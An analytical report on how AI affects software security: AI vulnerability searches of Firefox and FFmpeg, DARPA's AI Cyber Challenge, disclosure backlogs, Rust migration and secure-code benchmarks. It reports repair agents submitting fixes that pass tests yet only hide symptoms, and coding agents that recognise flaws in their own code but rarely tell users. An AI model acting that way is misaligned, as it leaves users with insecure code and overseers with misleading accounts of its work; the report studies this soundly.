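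The victim's losses can also be far larger than the attacker's income. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. Attackers with very low costs may launch attacks that earn them little and still do great harm.

Cheap AI labour helps defenders too. Withers notes that many organisations can adopt the same AI tools and share information about threats, which attackers find harder because they must work in secret. Defenders also decide how their systems respond to unknown users. Lohn's examples include locking an account after several wrong passwords, slowing suspicious connections and requiring a person's approval before anyone deletes important files. These measures can make an attack slower or more expensive even when the attacker's model is very capable.

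Withers raises a different concern, that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI on every system. Models often do better when they run for longer, which costs more. If a thorough search costs $500 per system, a company with 1,000 systems would pay $500,000 to search them all, while an attacker could search ten of them for $5,000. Withers also reports that the price of any given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. At that rate, the same search would cost the company at most $50,000 after one year. The company would therefore be at a disadvantage mainly in the newest and most expensive abilities, which matter most against wealthy attackers. Small companies are more at risk from attacks that are already cheap.

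### An outcome that depends on choices

Some analysts decline to predict which side AI will favour. Lohn considers the question too broad because attackers and defenders have many different goals. If AI made every kind of activity cheaper, defenders might gain because they currently spend more. But attackers might use their savings to attack more often, and those attacks might steal more data while causing fewer or shorter shutdowns of important systems. It would then be unclear which side had benefited.

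Lohn collected existing arguments about each side's advantages and asked how AI would change each one. His full study, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists forty-four expected effects. In the shorter brief, he was mildly optimistic for defenders overall, and thought AI would probably make networks harder to attack as long as defenders could keep up with the discovery of new flaws and use AI reliably.

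Several of Lohn's recommendations aim to make those conditions more likely. He wants funders and AI developers to reward reliability on simple jobs, because defenders have thousands of settings to adjust and alerts to read. Developers currently get more credit for showing that a model can do something new, and new abilities are more useful to attackers. He also advises organisations to stay able to run important systems by hand, and to rehearse for an AI system suddenly finding many flaws of one kind.

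In May 2025, Lohn thought layered defences looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers, which is one of the optimists' main arguments. He sounded more worried in December, after Anthropic disclosed the campaign that used Claude Code. He wrote an article warning that such defences could break down against attackers who adapt and work at large scale, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). The campaign is a reason to doubt that having to complete a long chain of steps will stop an AI intruder, but it does not show how often layered defences fail.

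Withers also writes that the balance is "not predetermined". He says he gives more space to the ways attackers could gain because the consequences would be serious, and he does not claim that the evidence for them is stronger. In September 2025 he called an AI system that could carry out an entire attack "speculative", but that judgement was soon out of date. He wants the US government to buy software that is secure by default, hold suppliers to account for failures and fund defensive research. He also suggests that developers of powerful models could give maintainers of critical software early access so they can find and fix flaws.

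The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, also leaves open which side will benefit more. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, concentrates on organisations that may not manage alone, such as municipal water systems and electric utilities. It proposes giving them money, technical help and free open-source versions of some defensive tools. This would be a more direct response than better models to the problem Murphy and Stone describe.

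Lohn's claim that the outcome depends on policy is useful because he names conditions that people can check, such as whether AI-written fixes are reliable and whether defenders can install them fast enough. Without such conditions, the claim could be too vague to be wrong.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions of fact:

- Do flaws run out? Mozilla's engineers say that a program has a finite number of them. Withers considers the supply in complex software "effectively inexhaustible" as long as developers keep working as they do now, though he wrote before the large search of Firefox. It would support Mozilla if stronger models found fewer and fewer serious flaws in the same code.
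- Is new code safer? Murphy and Stone expect AI review to reduce the number of bugs per line, but take no position on whether the total will fall, since AI also produces more code. Habits may be slow to change. In 2007 MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" types of flaw that programmers could easily avoid, and Withers reports that most are still among the common and dangerous ones.
- Do fixes arrive in time? The two sides differ on whether organisations can speed up installation as much as AI speeds up the writing of exploits.
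- Who gets strong models first? How much early access helps defenders depends on how soon other developers catch up, and on whether weaker models can find flaws that stronger ones miss.
- Do defenders notice intruders? An AI agent that makes its own decisions needs fewer instructions from outside, and Withers points out that defenders have often caught intruders by spotting such messages. Lohn sees a difficulty for the intruder, which may have to use a small model on the machines it has compromised or risk an alert by exchanging data with a larger model elsewhere.
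- Can defenders stop software that spreads by itself? WannaCry relied on one Windows flaw, so machines with the fix for that flaw were immune. An AI-driven worm would not depend on a single flaw, so defenders would have to slow it down or detect it without knowing in advance which one it will use.

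## Finding and fixing flaws in existing software

A flaw that an AI system finds stays exploitable until someone confirms it, then writes and releases a fix. AI can help with all of this work, but so far it has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them.

### How an AI system audits code

An audit starts with a decision about where to look. FFmpeg, a free software library that browsers and streaming services use to process video, has about 1.5 million lines of code. *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, the security company depthfirst's account of its own audit, describes an AI agent that maps where outside data enters the program and follows it through the code. Mozilla took a simpler approach with Firefox. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes running many copies of a model at once, each searching one file. Engineers choose the files using both their own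 judgement and automated signals.

The model reads the code and proposes a specific way it could fail. For example, depthfirst's agent examined an FFmpeg file that rebuilds video from network packets. The packets contain small markers that FFmpeg should discard. When FFmpeg skipped a marker, it moved its writing position forward by whatever size the sender had declared, but reserved no memory for the gap. A sender might therefore be able to make FFmpeg write the next piece of video outside the reserved memory.

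A hypothesis like this can be wrong, for example because an earlier check rejects oversized markers, so the system tests it by writing an input that should trigger the fault and running the program on it. For the video flaw, a single 183-byte packet was enough to control which instruction FFmpeg executed next. Many systems combine this step with fuzzing. The model works out from the code what a valid file looks like and writes a few examples, and the fuzzer then generates huge numbers of variations on them. If the model's attempt to trigger the fault comes close but fails, the fuzzer can vary that too.

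Requiring a working test also filters out false reports. In Mozilla's first experiments, models such as GPT-4 only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. Mozilla now runs each test on a special build of Firefox that stops when the program uses memory wrongly. According to Techzine's *Mozilla*, a second model reviews the first model's findings, and Mozilla sees almost no false alarms. This method suits memory errors because they usually cause a crash. If a flaw lets someone log in without a password, nothing crashes, and the system needs another way to recognise the failure.

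Once the system has removed duplicates, a model can draft a fix. It has to look for the cause, which may be far from where the program crashed. In the FFmpeg example, reserving more memory would stop the crash, but FFmpeg would still fail to move its reading position past the marker and so treat the marker's contents as video data.

To check the fix, the system rebuilds the program, reruns the input that caused the fault, and runs the project's own tests to see whether everything else still works. If something fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. More thorough systems also try other inputs that trigger the same flaw, fuzz the repaired program for a few minutes, or ask another model whether the change removes the cause of the flaw. Mozilla still relies on people to write and review fixes, and more than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort.

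### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether software could find and fix flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025, where each team's system worked by itself for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Most of these flaws imitated old ones but were newly written, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

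Between them, the seven finalist systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The often-quoted figures of 77% found and 61% patched come from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, which assumed 70 planted flaws. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, according to an editor's note in its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). No single system found as many flaws as the group did. Even Team Atlanta's winning system failed every challenge that used one particular Java program, though other teams found flaws in it.

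Older tools could have found many of the 54. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the competition's records and ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on the same programs. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed. For 15 of those, the organisers had told the systems which code had recently changed, which narrowed the search. Language models also helped when an input had to follow a complicated format, such as PDF. They did badly when the input had to pass through several steps of encryption, because their small errors added up.

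The systems were less reliable when they could not test a claim. The organisers sent them 13 warnings, five of them false, in the format that code-checking tools use. Two systems that relied mainly on a language model's verdict judged ten and nine of the warnings correctly. Two others, which first looked for an input that triggered the flaw, made no mistakes, but one judged only seven warnings and the other only one.

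Much of the ranking depended on whether a system kept running. Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, Trail of Bits, largely because its system stayed active throughout. The performance of two rivals dropped after a challenge that used Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, took up about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed them.

The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with fixes for 12. Each completed task cost about $152 on average, and the average fix took 45 minutes. Automated repair can therefore be quick and cheap, at least on flaws like these. About half of the planted flaws were easy enough for a single basic technique to find or repair, so the contest is a weak guide to how AI would do on the hardest flaws.

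### Fixes that pass the tests and are still wrong

Automatic checks miss many bad fixes. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple repair agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them, then had experts review the fixes that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of the 53 passing fixes (38%) from Claude Code and 26 of the 57 (46%) from MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent taken from Team Atlanta's system.

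Some of the rejected fixes hid the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent would often add a fixed limit on repetitions and leave the cause alone. Others closed only one route to the flaw. Some changed what the program did. One fix to an image library, for instance, gave pixels at edges the wrong colours. A few added new bugs, including a memory leak.

Since a published fix gives away the flaw, an incomplete one can leave users worse off than before.

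The best contest systems made fewer mistakes. About 16% of Team Atlanta's submitted fixes were wrong, as were 21% of Trail of Bits' fixes. The more accurate systems tested each fix against several inputs, fuzzed the repaired program or had a model criticise the result. The team Shellphish submitted no wrong fixes, though Zhang and colleagues think this probably reflects strict filtering and the particular flaws its system patched. Two other finalists had only 32% and 23% of their fixes correct, mainly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges.

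The two simple agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so current models may well do better. But unless the error rate falls close to zero, someone who understands the program still has to read each fix before releasing it.

### From findings to released fixes

Anthropic made its limited release of Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. About 50 partner organisations search their own code, while Anthropic searches open-source projects and reports what it finds to their maintainers, the people who look after each project. The "more than 23,000 findings" in many accounts of the project were possible flaws that Claude had flagged by May 2026, most of which nobody had checked. Anthropic (2026) gives newer figures for the open-source search, as of 2 November 2026:

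| Stage | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Possible flaws that Claude models flagged | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Candidates that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real | 6,009 |
| Reported | Findings that maintainers received, checked or unchecked | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
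| Patched | Reported flaws for which maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, so few were false. But the confirmed bugs include some that had already been reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Claude also overrates how serious some flaws are. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 candidates that it had rated high or critical. Of these, 91% were real, but only 62% deserved one of those ratings, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

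Maintainers have released fixes for about 12% of the reported flaws. That is twice the share in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones. The backlog has still grown, because over that period about 21 flaws a day were added to the reported total and only about three a day to the patched total.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Some maintainers release a fix without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some fixes. Many maintainers were also already overloaded. By November, the first reason explained much less. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have no known fix more than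 five months later.

Outsiders have found the figures hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. In an early count, VulnCheck found 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which named Glasswing. About three weeks after Anthropic opened its public list of findings, VulnCheck could see only 27 fixed flaws there, although Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories. Garrity's July figure of 27 patched findings probably counts the same entries, and if so, it understates the number of fixes.

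Anthropic's claims have since become somewhat easier to check. By November its findings had received 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, though some findings have both. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before it releases the details. Anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the company has not changed its account, but only once the details are public.

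### The load on maintainers

A false report takes little effort to produce, but the maintainer may need hours to show that it is wrong. Anthropic says maintainers were already receiving a flood of poor AI-written reports when Glasswing began, and that some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. It also says that high- and critical-severity bugs take two weeks to patch on average. The 5,087 reports cover 680 projects, an average of about 7.5 each. A lone volunteer who handled that many one after another at that pace would need about 15 weeks.

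Of those reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first. If these are wrong as often as the reviewed ones, about 190 are false. Some maintainers ask for unchecked reports, presumably because they would rather start early and sort through them themselves. Unchecked reports could add to the backlog of a small project that did not ask for them.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, warns in Jacobs's *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that many open-source maintainers have neither access to the strongest models nor time to fix what the models find. Mozilla could put more than 100 people on the problem. Holley says executives at some large technology companies expect to move thousands of engineers to this work for months. Volunteer maintainers have no staff to move, though large companies depend on their code.

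Better bug reports can reduce maintainers' work. When Anthropic sent Mozilla its first batch of reports in early 2026, each came with a small test that reproduced the bug, and engineers began adding fixes within hours, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort and process reports.

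Companies that own the code can fix flaws faster. Anthropic says customers used Claude Security, its tool for scanning code and proposing fixes, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code rather than reporting flaws to volunteers and waiting. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those fixes were wrong. If the error rate was 16%, as for Team Atlanta, and reviewers caught none of the errors, more than 300 of the fixes would be faulty.

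AI-written fixes could help volunteer maintainers most, since many lack the time to write their own. But someone still has to review the fixes, and a maintainer who cannot keep up with bug reports may not be able to keep up with proposed fixes either. Paying more people to review code would address the shortage of reviewers more directly than finding more bugs would.

### Whether repeated searches find fewer flaws

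Firefox is a good test of Mozilla's claim that flaws are finite, because several AI systems have searched it in turn. Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws after the February search with Opus 4.6, and 14 of them (64%) were high-severity. It fixed 271 after the Mythos Preview search two months later, of which 180 (66%) were high-severity. The share of serious flaws was about the same, even though the stronger model found far more.

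Mozilla judges a flaw's severity mostly from the type of crash. A high rating means that an ordinary action, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, whether or not anyone has built an exploit.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Besides the 271, these included 41 from outside reporters and 111 that Mozilla found itself, about a third of them with older methods such as fuzzing. Holley had told *Wired* that the new tools could "cover, as far as we can tell, the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs". Mozilla was more cautious in its later technical account, where it said the team had not yet found all the hidden bugs.

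Later releases support the cautious view. In the advisory for Firefox 153, released in July, Mozilla (2026) credited individual researchers with finding several high-impact flaws, including an escape from the browser's sandbox. In October, Firefox 159 included 167 security fixes, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). The Brazilian site's headline credits OpenAI's tools with finding all 167 flaws. That is probably too many, since OpenAI claims its GPT-6 Cyber model found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

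The drop from 271 flaws to 81 could mean that Firefox has fewer left to find. It could also mean that OpenAI searched less of the code or spent less on the search. Some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April. A fair comparison would run both models on the same version of Firefox with the same budget.

The number of published CVEs is no better a measure. In Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs under three CVEs. It now publishes a separate advisory for each such bug, so the count would have risen even if Firefox had not changed. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn against judging security by CVE counts, partly because software makers do not have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves.

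FFmpeg fits less well with the view that flaws run out. Google's Big Sleep team used AI to find 13 vulnerabilities in it after two decades of fuzzing and manual audits. Anthropic then searched it with Mythos Preview and found more. depthfirst later found another 21 without access to Mythos Preview. It spent about $1,000, which it says is a tenth of what Anthropic spent. An attacker could have paid for a similar search.

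Twelve of the 21 flaws dated from 2012 or earlier, the oldest from 2003, so previous searches had probably missed them. Six had entered the code in 2024 or 2025, so FFmpeg was still gaining new flaws while people removed old ones. At least one flaw was serious, because the 183-byte packet could reach anyone who opened an attacker's video stream. These are the company's figures for its own product, but it lists every flaw and says all are fixed or have CVE numbers.

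There is no sign yet that flaws are running out in either program. This does not refute Mozilla's claim, because each new search used a different and often stronger tool, and a stronger tool may find old flaws that earlier searches missed.

### How often two searches find the same flaw

The overlap between two searches can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose that one search finds 100 flaws in a program and another finds 80, with 40 in both. The first search found half of the second search's flaws, which suggests that it found about half of all the flaws in the program. The estimated total is:

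N ≈ (100 × 80) / 40 = 200

The two searches found 140 different flaws between them, so about 60 would remain. If only four flaws had appeared in both searches, the estimate would be 2,000. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. In practice, easy flaws tend to turn up in both searches, so the true number is usually higher than the estimate.

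Both searches also have to examine the same version of the program. Software makers usually fix the flaws found in the first search before the second begins, so the second cannot find them again, however many others remain. depthfirst wanted to know whether its agent could rediscover the flaws that Google and Anthropic had found in FFmpeg, but it does not report how many the agent found.

Other evidence about overlap is limited. Of the 18 real flaws that DARPA counted in its contest, the maintainers had independently found and fixed one, which is too few matches to estimate how often findings overlap. Some of the less serious Firefox bugs from the Opus 4.6 search were of a kind that fuzzing also finds. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its total of reported flaws fell between October and November because many duplicated Anthropic's other findings. That fits the earlier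 hint of overlap between copies of one model, but it is weak evidence about attackers who use different tools.

Mozilla has also blocked some attacks without finding each flaw. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering prototypes in the browser's main process. Prototypes are shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Rather than fix each case separately, Mozilla changed the design so that these templates cannot normally be altered. Its engineers later saw in the logs of the AI searches that the models had tried to escape this way many times and failed.

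## Writing new software with fewer flaws

Mozilla stopped a whole kind of attack by locking Firefox's prototypes, without having to find each flaw that made it possible. Developers of new software can go further by choosing languages and designs that rule out certain mistakes from the start. AI has made some of these methods much less work, but it also writes a growing share of new code, and much of that code has flaws.

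The number of flaws in new software depends on the amount of code and the number of flaws per line. If a company uses AI to write three times as much code, and each line is half as likely to contain a flaw, it still introduces 50% more flaws. AI already writes a lot of code. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that US open-source contributors produced in 2024. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's statement that agents generate 75% of its new code. Neither figure shows how much the total amount of code has grown.

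### Memory errors and Rust

A running program keeps its data in numbered memory locations. In C, the language behind many operating systems, the programmer has to reserve space for each piece of data, stay inside that space, and release it exactly once. A program that writes past the end of its space has a buffer overflow, like the one depthfirst found in FFmpeg. A program that uses space it has already released has a use-after-free error. Either error can let an attacker control the contents of the program's memory, including the address of its next instruction. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), a report on the authors' work at Intel, attributes up to 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities to memory errors.

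The programming language Rust prevents most of these errors through rules enforced by its compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a program that can run. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program releases the data automatically when the owner is no longer in use. Other code can borrow the data, but the compiler rejects the program if a borrower could outlast the owner, or if one part of the program could change the data while another was reading it. Rust also checks that the running program stays inside its reserved space, and stops the program if it doesn't. An attacker may still be able to crash the program, but not to take it over in this way.

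This guarantee covers only "safe" Rust. Programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" when they need to do something the compiler cannot check, such as calling a C library or controlling hardware. A mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt data anywhere in the program. Rust also does not prevent logic errors, such as forgetting to check whether a user is allowed to delete a file.

### Moving old code to Rust

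Rewriting a large program by hand takes so long that most owners never try. AI made it practical for Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a browser, which gets over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner first wrote Bun in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer much as C does, and his team kept having to fix use-after-free errors one at a time. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days in May. The rewrite used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral judge of the model.

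Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked in parallel on the 1,448 files. Two other copies reviewed each change, seeing only the new code and told to assume it was wrong. One reviewer caught a memory error that the compiler had accepted. The new code handed a pipe to a C library that would close it later, but Rust freed the pipe's memory immediately, so the library would have kept using memory that had been freed. The copies then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and every failure in Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions.

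In July about 4% of the Rust code was still unsafe, or roughly 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Most of the unsafe blocks are a single line, such as a call into a C library. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated review from May, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that developers could turn about 9,300 of them into safe code. Sumner counted about 13,000 in July, which suggests that developers had converted few of them by then. The audit also found functions that the port wrongly presented as safe. The compiler doesn't protect code that calls such a function or warn about the call.

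By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One fault combined an old error at the end of a list, copied from the Zig code, with a new mistake that shrank the list, so real projects began to hit the error. The Zig version for macOS and Linux would have written past the end of the list. The Rust version crashed, which annoyed users but was much less useful to an attacker.

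Other figures are harder to interpret. A third-party log of changes, *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026), lists fixes for 36 security issues two days after Sumner merged the port. Some of these may have been in the Zig version too. The first official release in Rust, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August, and *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed 202 issues of all kinds two weeks later. By then many people were already using the port, because Anthropic had built it into Claude Code in June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of Rust files inside the program. A more informative measure would be the number of exploitable memory errors that outsiders find in the Rust version over a year or two, compared with the Zig version's record.

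In *Translating All C to Rust*, DARPA describes TRACTOR, a research programme that aims to automate this kind of work for old C code, and argues that bug-finding tools are not enough. One of its awards gives $5 million to a team from four universities, according to Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025).

Intel's TRACTOR tool gives the language model less freedom than Sumner did. Ordinary software picks one function or data structure at a time, starting with those the others depend on, and the model only translates it. A line at the top of each file makes the compiler reject any unsafe code, and the model tries again until the translation compiles. The tool then connects the new Rust code to the remaining C code so developers can test a partly translated program.

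Arvinte and Cornelius tried the tool on 80 small C projects that DARPA's evaluators had chosen for their difficult memory handling. With feedback from tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 75 of them so that every test passed, and GPT-5.4 translated 70. They also translated about 112,000 lines from libgit2, a library for tracking versions of files, without giving the model any tests. The result compiled and had no unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately. The model had left some file functions empty, which the compiler accepts. It had also written code that compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents, so the result was always "different". That mistake is memory-safe, but it could be a security flaw in code that checks permissions.

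It took eight hours of work and $6.50 in model fees to repair the translation enough to run the project's benchmark and get exact results from one command. The translation itself cost about 55 cents for each of 4,600 pieces, or roughly 2 cents a line. Translating Bun cost about 31 cents a line, including getting every test to pass. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and languages, but it suggests that Rust that compiles is much cheaper to produce than Rust that behaves like the original.

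Many old programs have few tests to check a translation against. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries, for about $13 per library, and the tests exercised an average of 88% of the branches in the code. None of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines, so it is unclear how well this would work on a program the size of Bun.

### Proof that code meets its specification

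A test checks a program on particular inputs, while a proof can cover every possible input. Suppose a bank has a function that moves money between accounts. A developer writes a specification for it in a mathematical language. The specification might say that the total amount of money stays the same and no balance falls below zero. Someone then writes a proof that the code always satisfies the specification, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. If the proof passes, both properties hold for every possible transfer, including those no tester would have thought of. Rust's compiler does something similar automatically, but only for a fixed set of memory safety properties.

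Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker rejects wrong steps and the model can try again, so mistakes do little harm and no person has to read the proof, however long it is. Automatic checks are less reliable for bug fixes, many of which pass every check and are still wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that pair a model with a proof checker, mainly in mathematics, and expect progress in mathematical reasoning to help verify safety-critical software as well. Software has an added difficulty because most programs have never had a precise statement of what they should do, whereas mathematicians usually start with a precise statement to prove.

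The specification can also be wrong. The bank's specification would accept a function that lets any customer empty another customer's account, because the total stays the same and no balance falls below zero. If a model writes the code, the specification and the proof, someone still has to read the specification and notice what is missing. Arvinte and Cornelius similarly warn that a model can write tests that always pass. As Withers observed, only a few small programs have full proofs. AI could reduce the work of writing proofs enough to make them practical for encryption libraries or the core of an operating system, where people can say exactly what the code should do. A wholesaler's web shop will be much harder to specify.

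### Safe defaults

Developers can also prevent flaws by making the secure option the default for programmers and customers. A router shipped with its own random password is safer than one that relies on each owner to change the password from "admin".

Library defaults can also affect whether code is secure. In one test from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent had to write a Java class that imports data from an archive. The usual function for reading this data format lets the file specify any type of object for the program to create, which an attacker can exploit. The model Kimi K3 used that function and wrote 33 checks of its own. Its class passed all 14 hidden tests of whether it worked but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safer function and passed both sets. If the usual function had been the safe one,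 Kimi K3's code would probably have been secure.

Changing the defaults of a popular library could improve a lot of AI-written code at once, without retraining any model. But it may also break programs that rely on the old behaviour, which gives maintainers a reason to hesitate.

### How secure AI-written code is

Wu and colleagues, some of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, built their benchmark from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each one, they removed the code around the flaw and asked an agent to rewrite it. They did this in three versions, removing a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded.

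The six agents produced working code for between 74% and 91% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, with code that was both working and secure for 25.1%. Wu and colleagues then ran four of the models again with one added sentence, which asked for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Working and secure | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
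| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Adding the reminder takes almost no effort and helps most of the models a great deal, so coding tools seem to have little reason to leave it out. Even with the reminder, most of the code was still insecure or did not work.

Wu and colleagues chose difficult cases in which human developers had already made a serious mistake, so these results do not mean that three-quarters of AI-written code is insecure. The original human code would have failed every security test, so the benchmark can't show whether AI writes safer code than people do. Some agents also reproduced the original open-source code from memory, including its flaw. This may be less of a problem when they write something new.

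Other benchmarks give similar results. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SecureVibeBench, which has 105 tasks based on past flaws in C and C++ projects. The best combination of agent and model produced correct and secure code 23.8% of the time. Code in actual use may look better. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis that found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI. The rates were highest for Python. Such scans miss some flaws and flag some code that has none.

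Direct comparisons with human programmers are less conclusive. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that two user studies of AI-assisted programmers reached partly conflicting conclusions. The number of published vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, but the count depends on how hard people search and includes flaws in old code. It remains unclear whether AI has raised or lowered the number of flaws per line of code.

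How often AI agents write secure code depends heavily on the type of flaw. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the six agents together wrote working and secure code for 34% of the tasks about memory safety, but for only 2.4% of those about server-side request forgery, where an attacker tricks a server into contacting another machine, and 0.7% of those about revealing private information. A good programmer checks the size of a buffer without being asked, but deciding which data a customer may see requires knowledge of the business that the instructions may not mention. Rust therefore helps most with the flaws that AI agents already avoid most often, and does little about those they almost always leave in.

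### Old flaws as templates for new ones

AI agents read the surrounding code before they write, and tend to copy its mistakes. Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this with 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. In each task, an agent had to fill in missing code where developers had once made a memory error. The researchers prepared two versions of each project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check.

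GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and withstood the known attack 91% of the time when the similar code was secure, and 42% of the time when that code was insecure. The average gap across five models was 35 percentage points. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones that they did not need to read, and the gap was about 8 points. Flaws in the existing code had little effect if the new program could not have the same kind of flaw.

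Telling a model to follow the project's style, as many developers would, widened the gap in the C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 points. A warning about copying bugs, or a general security reminder, cut it to between 11 and 32 points. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed every time when the similar code was secure, but only 68% of the time when the similar code was insecure.

The agents could often recognise their own mistakes. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. They rarely mentioned it unless asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about 12% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A separate review step should therefore catch many of these flaws, but if it found and correctly fixed 70 out of 100, 30 would remain for later agents to copy. Sun and colleagues requested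 reviews only of vulnerable code, so they did not measure how many false alarms a review would raise.

A reviewer from another company might catch more flaws. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models wrote working and secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the best single model. The 44% is an upper limit, because a developer would still have to recognise which version was secure.

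Sun and colleagues worry that flaws could accumulate as each copied mistake becomes a model for the next, but they tested only one round of changes. Their results give software makers another reason to search their existing code for flaws, because fixing one also removes an example that agents would otherwise follow.

### Break-ins that better code would not stop

New software replaces old software slowly. If a company rewrites 10% of its code each year, 59% of the original is still running after five years. Some old code will never move to a safer language. Arvinte and Cornelius point out that firmware, the software built into devices, often controls hardware directly and so needs unsafe code, and that some platforms may not support Rust at all. A factory that owns a 20-year-old controller usually does not have the controller's source code, and the manufacturer may no longer exist. Even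 when someone rewrites the software, many devices never receive updates.

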